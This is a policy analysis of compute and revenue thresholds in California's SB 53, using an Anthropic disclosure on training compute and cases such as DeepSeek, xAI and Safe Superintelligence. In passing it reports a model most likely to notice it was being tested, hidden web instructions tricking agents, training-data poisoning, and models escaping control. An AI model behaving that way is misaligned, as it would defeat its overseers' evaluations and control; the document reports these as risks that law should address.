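On December 4, 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that many of the models had used far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

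This weakens the efficiency forecast, but its legal meaning depends on how Anthropic counts. backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed on social media that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as the legal total does. The two totals may still differ when a new product is built on an older model. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses 4 × 10^25 more to turn it into a new product. If the company counts only the new work, it will report 4 × 10^25, but the legal total is 1.2 × 10^26, which makes the product a frontier model. Published accounts of the disclosure do not cover how Anthropic treats such cases, and Nesov suspects that it does continue training older models. It is therefore too early to conclude that any particular Claude model falls outside SB 53.

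The disclosure does not suggest that Anthropic itself falls outside SB 53. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer. But if Anthropic counts compute the way the law does, SB 53's reporting and framework duties do not cover its models below the threshold. And if Kaplan is right about the future, even a company with some of the world's most capable models could stay outside both laws.

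McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. As IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish expects the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's June proposal to affect the company more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic has an obvious interest in promoting its own proposal, but being affected more than most competitors would run against its interest.

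If efficiency improves sixfold a year, however, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. It would also bring in more firms. At the prices assumed above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million today and would cost about $1.6 million in five years. The investor David Sacks has made this objection to a federal bill that he attributes to Anthropic. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill, which sets its threshold at 10^25, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The falling cost supports his prediction if the law has only a compute threshold, at least for companies that train their own models, but not if the law also has a revenue or spending condition, like the one in Anthropic's June proposal.

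The threshold may also cover more models again without any change in the law, because companies often use better methods to build stronger models rather than to save compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. He also argues that if the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it. If these guesses, which come from one outsider, are right, the threshold still covers the strongest models but misses many just behind them.

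### Which operations count

Even a developer that wants to obey the law may not know how much of its compute counts toward the threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model first generates attempts at a problem and then learns from them. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, the share rises to about 77 percent. The natural reading of the laws counts all of this as compute for reinforcement learning, but a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to argue that the discarded attempts were inference.

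Synthetic data raises the same problem at an earlier stage. Developers often use one model to write training text for another, and the laws do not specify whether the compute this takes is part of the new model's "original training run". A model with one trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^25 operations to write ten trillion tokens, which is a fifth of the threshold.

If a developer abandons a training run after 6 × 10^25 operations and starts again from scratch, the first attempt contributes nothing to the final model's abilities. Counting that compute would make sense in a law aimed at companies with large resources, but not in one that uses compute to predict what a model can do. The abandoned run may still matter, because starting a run meant to exceed 10^26 operations can bring a firm under the law before it has a working model.

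With distillation, it is hard to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward each student. Suppose a teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and each of its ten students took 2 × 10^25. Each student's own compute is far below the threshold. Adding the teacher's full total, as Curl suggests, puts each student far above it, while adding a tenth of that total brings each to 5 × 10^25, which is below it again. Counting the full total is better if the concern is capability, because a student is no less capable when the same teacher is used to train others. But a company that trains on the output of a competitor's model usually does not know how much compute that model took.

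Outsiders have even less to go on, because the leading companies generally keep their training compute secret. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and revised his inputs after the disclosure. The formula from the first section shows how much depends on them. With 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, his earlier assumptions, it gives

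6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26

With 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, his new ones, it gives

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Both sets of numbers looked plausible to a careful observer, and the legal threshold lies between the two results. To check a developer's total, a regulator will need the developer's own records.

### The case for compute as a first filter

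Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the standard defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is correlated with capability and risk, can be quantified, is known early in a model's development, and can be checked by outsiders, and that no other measure combines these advantages as well. They recommend it as an initial filter, not as an accurate measure of risk. Regulators would use it to pick out models for notification and closer examination, then use tests of the models to decide which precautions are necessary.

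The point about timing has held up best, because developers still have to plan training runs in advance. The claim about outside checks looks weaker after Anthropic's disclosure, and so does the correlation with capability, especially across companies or across models from different years.

Risk also depends on how a model tends to behave, which further complicates its correlation with compute. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four recent Claude models. According to 机器之心, the scores (lower is better) improved with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. A larger model can still do more damage if something goes wrong. But if the pattern is real, a developer that stays under a compute limit by combining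 a small model with intense reinforcement learning may end up with a less trustworthy model.

The alternatives to compute also have faults. Capability tests come late, after the developer already has the model. Pretraining loss is available earlier, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to set common limits for AI companies. Kaplan objects that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, since customers do not pay for low loss. Compute is harder to manipulate. A company can exploit the accounting questions above, but otherwise it can lower its compute only by performing fewer operations, which makes its model less capable unless its methods improve. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose avoiding the problem by regulating companies according to their spending on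 AI research and development.

Heim and Koessler's argument supports having a compute threshold more strongly than it supports the one in the state laws. A first filter should be set low because later review can clear a harmless model but cannot catch a dangerous one the filter missed. The state laws provide no later review for models below 10^26 operations, so officials have no routine way to learn that the filter missed a dangerous model.

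## Which forecasting mistakes a revenue test corrects

The argument that a revenue test protects a law against bad forecasts about compute goes like this:

1. Forecasts of how much compute developers will use, and of what their models will be able to do with it, are often wrong.
2. Officials can observe a company's revenue without forecasting how anyone will train models.
3. A law that uses revenue as well as compute will therefore depend less on those forecasts.

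The first premise is true. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated a projection that some models would take about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Anyone who took that as a guide to leading models in general would have expected far more compute than Anthropic's disclosure shows it used for its 2026 models, although the disclosure doesn't refute a projection about "some models".

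The second premise is mostly true. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour a trigger based on spending. They argue that frontier companies change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow. Both points also apply to revenue. In addition, SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so the figure exists before the duties begin.

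Determining a developer's revenue still takes some judgement, because SB 53 does not define "annual gross revenues". Suppose customers pay $600 million for access to a developer's model through a cloud company, which keeps 20 percent. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts the full price and $480 million if it counts only what it receives, and the legal threshold lies between the two. Accounting rules settle many such cases, but a private company may not publish the result. A developer is less likely to get under the threshold by splitting its business in two, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking law uses similar tests of common control to prevent this kind of evasion.

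A bigger problem with the second premise is that revenue has little to do with training methods. Officials can therefore observe it without forecasting those methods, but nobody will learn from a developer's accounts that a new method has made small models dangerous.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the law joins the two conditions.

### What "and" does

Let C be the set of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold, and let R be the set of companies with over $500 million in revenue. The upper tier is the overlap between them:

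upper tier = C ∩ R

Every company in the overlap is already in C, so the revenue test can remove companies from the upper tier but never add one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten companies meet a law's compute threshold and eight of them also meet its revenue threshold. Computation then gets cheaper, so sixty companies meet the compute threshold, and fourteen of them also meet the revenue threshold. The number of companies with the heaviest duties would rise from ten to sixty if the law used only the compute threshold, but from eight to fourteen if it required both.

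If methods instead improve and five other companies build dangerous models with 3 × 10^25 operations each, the law covers none of the five, with or without a revenue test.

The third step of the argument is therefore half right, because a revenue test makes the upper tier less sensitive to mistakes that put too many companies in C, but not to mistakes that put too few there. The test also has a drawback when the compute forecast is correct. In the example, it exempts two of the original ten companies from the heaviest duties before anything has changed.

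### Four mistaken forecasts

| What lawmakers failed to foresee | Effect on the compute threshold | What the revenue test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Computation gets much cheaper, and small firms train models above 10^26 operations | It covers too many firms | Small firms move to the lower tier but keep the basic duties |
| Training becomes more efficient, and dangerous models need fewer than 10^26 operations | It misses those models | Nothing |
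| Capability comes increasingly from inference compute | It misses models that become dangerous when they run for longer or in large numbers | Nothing |
| Leading developers stay below 10^26 operations | It misses some of the best models, and perhaps their developers | Nothing, even if the developers earn billions |

The revenue test helps most when computation gets cheaper. The law firm Orrick's guide to SB 53, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warns that advances in computing and continued investment could push more models over the compute threshold, which it calls "scope creep". The guide presents the yearly review of the definitions as the law's answer, but the revenue test works sooner because it needs no new legislation.

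At the prices assumed in the previous section, 10^26 operations will cost about $16 million in five years. If a startup with $30 million in revenue pays for a run just over that size, it will have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it won't need a framework. This fits one of the Legislature's aims in the act's findings, to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", in AGORA's copy. However, the relief depends only on the company's revenue, so a small company at the frontier gets it too.

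The test also saves officials some work. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a compute threshold comes to cover many ordinary models, it could draw regulators' attention away from the most dangerous ones, at a time when governments have little technical expertise. With the revenue test, California would not receive summaries of internal risk assessments from dozens of startups, though it would still have to review their incident reports.

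But cheap computation also brings in big companies that do little AI work. If a bank with $20 billion in revenue spends $16 million on a model just over the threshold, it gets the heaviest duties, even if the model is years behind the best. The revenue test cannot correct this over-inclusion. *More on SB 53* argues that the law gives such companies a reason to license somebody else's model instead of building one, and that nearly all of them would do so anyway because building a frontier model is expensive and difficult. This argument is good at today's prices but would be weaker if the cost of computation fell by almost 90 percent.

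A compute threshold that moves with the frontier could exempt both the startup and the bank. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a rule that would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model to date, with the threshold updated every three months. If the largest model had taken 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^26, and neither company would reach it. But officials would have to know the size of the largest training run, which companies usually keep secret. Like the revenue test, the rule would also correct only over-inclusion, not under-inclusion, because the record for the largest model can only rise and so the threshold would not fall when developers learned to do more with less compute.

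OpenAI's small reasoning models illustrate the second row of the table. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini, released alongside o1, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly too small to fall under SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. OpenAI's revenue would not change such a model's status under SB 53, because a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, whatever its developer's revenue.

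The third row concerns compute that developers use after training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent audits of AI companies, cites pretraining compute as a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference compute have become more important. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so inference is the larger gap. A developer can use more inference compute by letting one model reason for longer or by running many copies at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel is less dangerous than one big model just because each took less compute to train.

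Revenue gives some indication of how much inference a company runs, since a company that runs its models for millions of customers usually charges them. But if a law covers only developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, a company below the compute threshold is exempt however high its revenue.

The case in the fourth row weakens the hedge most because it involves the companies lawmakers had in mind. A new company that reached the frontier without crossing the compute threshold would be outside both tiers, whatever it earned. A revenue test also doesn't measure what models can do or how fast AI is speeding up research, which Sam McCandlish of Anthropic thinks regulation should consider as well as the size of single training runs, IT之家 reported.

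### "Or", and revenue alone

Lawmakers could require companies to meet either condition instead of both, or drop the compute condition. The next table shows which of five invented companies would have the heaviest duties under these rules, and under one that still requires both conditions but lowers the compute threshold to 10^25.

| Company | 10^26 alone | 10^26 and $500 million | 10^26 or $500 million | $500 million alone | 10^25 and $500 million |
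|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory: 3 × 10^26 operations, $5 billion in revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Startup: 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Efficient rich laboratory: 5 × 10^25 operations, $5 billion | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer: trains no models, $50 billion | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient startup: 5 × 10^25 operations, $50 million | No | No | No | No | No |

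A law that covered any company above either the compute or the revenue threshold would reach a rich laboratory that trains efficiently, which current laws miss, but it would also reach a large retailer. A test based on revenue alone has the same fault. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and manufacturers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Even if all ten had enough revenue, they would make up only about one in 900 of the companies above the revenue threshold.

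The heavier duties might not burden the retailer much, because SB 53 requires a framework for a company's frontier models, and a company without any would have almost nothing to put in it. But the efficient laboratory has no frontier models either, so joining the compute and revenue tests with "or" in the definition of a large developer would add little unless lawmakers also extended the duties to smaller models.

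The European Union's AI Act has several ways to cover a model without covering every large company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. Officials can also consider other measures, including test results, the size of the data set, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to models that the numerical thresholds miss. Officials can therefore use their judgement to cover a model below the compute threshold, but developers have less certainty in advance about whether the rules will apply to them.

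A revenue test also lets lawmakers lower the compute threshold while keeping startups out of the upper tier, as the last column of the table shows. The test itself adds no companies, but it makes it easier to correct under-inclusion by lowering the threshold. California and New York have not used it this way, since both kept the threshold at 10^26. Even if they did, their rules would still miss the efficient startup, as every rule in the table does.

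### What one model above the threshold changes

A company that has trained a single model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever else it trains. For established companies, this gives some protection against the fourth mistake. In the thread started by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably took more. If he is right, and the legal count gives the same result, Opus 5.5 is enough to put Anthropic in the upper tier, but Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report for Opus 4.8.

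The smaller models can still matter when they work with a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The two might be very dangerous together, even though neither is alone. SB 53 probably covers at least part of that risk. When a frontier model works with other software, the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the resulting harm only if the frontier model did not contribute materially to it. The definition does not apply if all the models in the system are below the threshold.

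A large developer's framework may also improve how the developer handles its other models, since a company is unlikely to run a separate, weaker security system for its small ones. But the law does not require the same security for those models, because it defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model.

This protection also weakens over time. Suppose a company trains one frontier model in 2026 and keeps every later model below 10^26 operations. On the natural reading of "has trained", it would still be a frontier developer in 2030, but its framework would have to cover only the 2026 model, which it may have stopped using.

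### The forecasts inside a revenue test

A revenue test also relies on predictions, but about business rather than compute. It assumes that frontier work brings in revenue, that last year's revenue is a good guide to this year's, and that $500 million will remain a suitable threshold.

An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, presents the first assumption as a benefit, arguing that the $500 million threshold places responsibility on the companies with the most powerful and potentially most dangerous systems. That may be true of the biggest developers today, but the threshold cannot ensure it. Training also comes before sales, and money from investors doesn't count as revenue. Suppose a new company starts training a frontier model in January 2027, releases it that July, and earns $300 million by the end of the year and $900 million in 2028. It would have only the basic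 duties until it entered the upper tier in January 2029, two years after it began training and eighteen months after the release.

The second assumption fails when a company grows quickly. A frontier developer that earns $40 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 does not count as a large developer until January 1, 2028. It can go all of 2027 without a published framework, even though its revenue that year is well above the threshold. In one year, the 25,000-chip cluster described in the first section could complete three consecutive training runs of 10^26 operations.

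How long a company stays in the lower tier depends on its growth rate. The table starts from revenue of $40 million in 2026.

| Growth in revenue per year | First calendar year above $500 million | Revenue in that year | Large from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2030 | $640 million | January 2031 |
| 3 times | 2029 | $1.08 billion | January 2030 |
| 10 times | 2028 | $4 billion | January 2029 |
| 17.5 times | 2027 | $700 million | January 2028 |

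The growth rates are assumptions. Few companies can sustain the higher ones for long, but a developer whose model suddenly becomes popular could do so for a year or two. At tenfold growth, the company earns $4 billion in 2028 but stays in the lower tier all year. The delay is most serious for a company whose customers are adopting its model fastest.

The same rule delays relief for a company whose revenue is shrinking. If revenue falls from $700 million in 2027 to $200 million in 2028, the company remains subject to the full duties until the end of 2028.

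The revenue test lags because the hedge depends on revenue that officials can observe, so it uses last year's figure. A test based on this year's revenue would require companies to forecast their own sales. California could shorten the lag by using revenue from the latest four quarters, but companies would then have to check several times a year whether they meet the threshold.

The third assumption weakens more slowly. SB 53 fixes the $500 million figure in dollars and does not adjust it for inflation, as SB 1047 would have done with its $100 million cost threshold. If prices rise 3 percent a year, the threshold after ten years is worth

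$500 million ÷ 1.03^10 ≈ $372 million

in today's money. A company could then enter the upper tier with about a quarter less real revenue than it needs now. Inflation therefore slowly undoes the relief for smaller firms.

Legislatures can leave statutory thresholds unchanged for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a federal labour law that exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500,000 from some record-keeping duties. Congress set that figure in 1989, and it was still in force when the report came out in 2025, although prices had more than doubled.

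Still, if inflation erodes a quarter of the revenue threshold's value in ten years, that error is small compared with those in the compute forecasts. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 83 percent in one year. Growth in the AI industry could make the revenue threshold outdated much sooner than inflation would. If $500 million becomes ordinary revenue for a young AI company, the test will no longer separate the richest developers from the rest, and more of the firms that cheap computation brings over the compute threshold will face the heaviest duties.

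## Whether a developer's revenue tracks the risk of its models

Even if legislators keep a revenue threshold up to date, it could still put the heaviest duties on the wrong companies. Revenue is a useful proxy for risk only if it rises and falls with something that affects the risk. It might indicate what a developer's models can do, how widely people use them, or how much the developer can afford to spend on safety.

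The revenue test affects only developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations, so its value as a measure of risk depends on whether those with more than $500 million in revenue pose more risk than the others in that small group. Across the whole economy, revenue surely has some connection with the power of a company's AI models, because very small businesses can't pay for a big training run, but the compute threshold already excludes those businesses.

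### What the models can do

Revenue helps developers build more capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In an article on the leading laboratories' share of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic add compute faster than the world as a whole. Much of that money goes to staff and experiments, which don't count toward the compute threshold. If two developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and only one has $5 billion in sales, that developer has probably tried far more methods first.

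Revenue also indicates how useful customers find a model, and a model that repairs software well enough to earn billions can probably find weaknesses in software too. Revenue could therefore make up for some of the faults of training compute as a measure. According to Epoch AI's critique of compute-based policies, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced stronger models. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and training in reasoning. If these methods make a model more useful, its sales should rise even if its training compute is miscounted.

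A developer can buy chips with investors' money as well as with revenue, but the law counts only revenue. Revenue also comes from models the developer has already released, while its newest model is usually the most capable.

A more basic difficulty is that capabilities spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons. Revenue would then help identify the companies that developed this capability first, but not the ones that caught up. They answer that the leading companies would still pose other risks, such as sophisticated deception by a model during training, but admit that they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier.

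### How many people use them

The best argument for a link between revenue and risk is that both grow with use. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare widely used AI systems to large banks, whose failure can damage the whole economy. They imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker could hide instructions on web pages to trick AI agents into revealing private information, or plant material in the training data that makes the model malfunction later. Many systems might then fail at once, even if the model had no special ability to cause a catastrophe.

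Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI with medicines. Once a company has shipped a batch of a drug, its later actions usually don't make that batch more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on constant monitoring by the company that runs it. This is a good reason to regulate the company as well as the model, although they propose to select companies by their spending rather than their revenue.

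More users also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that each year one user in 100 million causes a serious incident, and that users act independently. With N users, the probability of at least one incident in a year is

1 − (1 − 10^-8)^N

This is about 1 percent for a million users and over 99 percent for 500 million.

Revenue is a rough measure of use, however, because it also depends on price. A developer that processes 50 trillion tokens a year at $12 per million has $600 million in revenue. One that processes 1,000 trillion at 40 cents per million has $400 million. Only the first passes the revenue test, although the second has twenty times as much use. For open-weight models, revenue may not reflect use at all, because the developer earns nothing when somebody downloads a model and runs it on their own machines.

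The number of users also matters less when someone wants help with a weapon, because a terrorist needs only one capable model and may well choose an obscure one with weak safeguards. The number of users is irrelevant if a model escapes its developer's control during testing.

SB 53 also covers only part of the systemic risk that makes the argument from use attractive. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires both large damage and a particular cause, such as help with a weapon or a loss of control. If an ordinary flaw made millions of AI agents stop working and cost businesses $2 billion, the damage would be large enough, but the cause would probably not qualify.

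### What the developer can afford

The law's wording fits this third meaning best. AGORA's copy of SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to keep "frontier developer" aimed at companies at the frontier and "large frontier developer" aimed at "well-resourced" ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly describes a law designed for the largest developers and for the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks. On this reading, the law uses compute as a proxy for danger and revenue as a proxy for a developer's ability to address it.

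Safety work takes money. Twenty specialists in biology, computer security and model testing, at $500,000 each, would cost $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and a third for one with $30 million in revenue.

Gross revenue is a crude measure even of a developer's resources. A company with $600 million in sales may be losing billions, while a startup with no sales may hold $2 billion from investors. The bigger problem is that justifying the threshold by resources conflicts with justifying it by risk. If more money lets a developer make its models safer, a model from a poor developer is more dangerous than the same model from a rich one, yet the revenue test exempts the poor developer. It may be fair to require more of richer companies, but the reason would be their ability to pay, not the risk of their models.

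Companies with high revenue don't always spend heavily on safety testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven companies, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Meta, which had far more revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI, did not.

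Competition can also outweigh wealth. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them would have required a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But the pressure came from having a valuable business to protect, which high revenue indicates.

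### Chilson's objection

Technology policy writer Neil Chilson argues in *More on SB 53* that the exemption for small companies contradicts the law's purpose. If legislators worry about what powerful models can do, a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a small startup trained it. He sees the exemption as a compromise that helped Senator Wiener build a coalition. He also thinks the Legislature came close to admitting the exemption was temporary when it found that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future. He advises startups to plan as though it will shrink or vanish.

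Chilson doesn't want to extend the duties to startups. He thinks the risks are small and that the law's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of any size. His objection is that the law is inconsistent, so someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously can accept it and conclude that the law should cover more companies.

A defender of the test can reasonably reply that the startup's model has fewer users, and so fewer opportunities to cause accidents or failures that spread through the economy. But that reply doesn't work for weapons or loss of control, so Chilson is right about those risks, which are central to the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

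He also objects that company-wide revenue is not tied to AI work. He cites a NAICS Association figure of roughly 9,100 American companies with revenue above $500 million, many of which do not focus on developing AI models.

The compute condition resolves most of this concern. The think tank Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies. Chilson himself expects companies outside the AI industry to license models instead of building them, and he predicts that California will try to regulate those companies later.

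This reply shows that the law doesn't burden thousands of retailers, but not that retail sales are relevant when a retailer's subsidiary does train a frontier model.

### Developers on both sides of the line

The next table applies the two tests to real companies. Few of them publish both figures, so several of the results are conditional.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | Tier under SB 53 |
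|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown, probably little | Lower if it has begun a run above 10^26, otherwise none |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on both figures |
| DeepSeek | About 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 (2024), unknown for later models | Unknown, and would include an affiliated hedge fund | None on V3's figures |
| Moonshot AI | About 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 (2025), unknown for later models | Unknown | None on K2's figures |
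| Google | No published total | Over $400 billion in 2025 for its parent, Alphabet | Upper if any model exceeds 10^26 |
| xAI | Above 10^26 for Grok 3 and Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimates | Includes the social network X | Upper, if combined revenue exceeded $500 million |
| Anthropic | Below 10^26 for most models released in 2026 | Reportedly near $20 billion a year in early 2026 | Upper if any model exceeds 10^26 |

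Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion. That would pay for about 21 training runs at the threshold of 10^26 operations, at the earlier assumed price of $139 million per run. The company could therefore afford to become a frontier developer without approaching $500 million in revenue.

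The law firm Steptoe warns that a developer's affiliates could include major investors, whose revenue might put Safe Superintelligence over the threshold. Unless one of its investors controls the company, though, Safe Superintelligence could have a model as strong as any in the world and owe the state only the basic duties.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 and then began selling a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Sales of this service could make its revenue grow quickly. Its tier also depends on whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute from the original training run, and that question is unsettled.

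DeepSeek is the standard example of a small developer with an important model. It reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, about one thirtieth of the threshold. At the price assumed here this costs $4.6 million, not far from the $6 million that DeepSeek's R1 model purportedly cost. CSIS notes that the full cost of the work behind R1 seems to have been much higher. On V3's figures, DeepSeek is outside both tiers, so the compute threshold excludes it before revenue matters.

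DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund, which makes the two companies affiliates under SB 53's definition. If DeepSeek trained a larger model, High-Flyer's revenue from a good year on the Chinese stock market could help put DeepSeek in the law's upper tier, even though that revenue would not make DeepSeek's models any more dangerous.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, published similar figures for Kimi K2. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 training operations. Newer models from both companies may have used much more.

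Google has the opposite problem, because Alphabet's revenue is about 800 times the threshold but comes mostly from advertising. If Google closed its AI laboratory, Alphabet would still pass the revenue test. The test therefore provides almost no information about Google's models, and the company's place in the upper tier depends on its training compute, which it doesn't publish.

xAI's tier under the law may depend on revenue unrelated to its models. The company bought X in 2025, so the law counts the social network's advertising and subscription revenue along with whatever xAI earns from its Grok models. An independent laboratory with the same models and AI sales might be in the lower tier.

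Anthropic is the best-documented case of a laboratory that has not released its best model. 机器之心 reports that the charts in Kaplan's essay include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The essay's disclosure about training runs below 10^26 operations concerned released models, so it doesn't show how much compute was used to train these three.

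Even if the November model is above the threshold, Anthropic doesn't owe a transparency report on it until the company deploys it. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic's framework must cover internal use, but the risk summaries it sends to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so the public won't see them.

Anthropic has these duties because it sells other models. A laboratory with an equally strong internal model but no products would have little or no revenue. It would therefore fall in SB 53's lower tier and be exempt from the rules on internal use, which require the framework and the summaries. The state might learn nothing about the model until a critical safety incident or a whistleblower's report.

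Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a developer might use a powerful model to make money on the financial markets without selling access to it. Its trading income might count toward the revenue test, but this is uncertain because SB 53 doesn't define gross revenues. If the developer used the model only for research, the model would bring in no income to count.

The most serious risk may also arise from internal research, which doesn't require any customers. Kaplan writes that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how a misaligned model could spread its faults if a developer used it to train new models or to watch for security threats.

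### Who has complied with SB 53

SB 53 doesn't create a public register of the companies it covers. Outsiders have to infer the list from published frameworks and estimates of training compute.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, written specifically for SB 53, shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher, who writes about the work of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, considers the framework much less substantial than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines levels of risk but doesn't attach binding precautions to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed from the voluntary policy its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

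OpenAI, Google and xAI have also published frameworks, but each began as a voluntary policy, so having a framework is poor evidence that the law covers a company. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that had published or updated a framework in 2025, before the law required one.

Independent estimates of SB 53's reach disagree. CSIS concluded that the law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. It used Epoch AI's May 2026 list, which had three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It also relied partly on the two companies' own revenue projections, whereas the law's threshold applies to revenue from the previous year.

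Brookings' estimate of five to eight companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But Brookings states that no current model meets the compute threshold. If that were true, a company would be covered only if it had begun a larger training run, and Brookings doesn't identify any. It seems to have counted rich AI companies without checking that they also pass the compute test.

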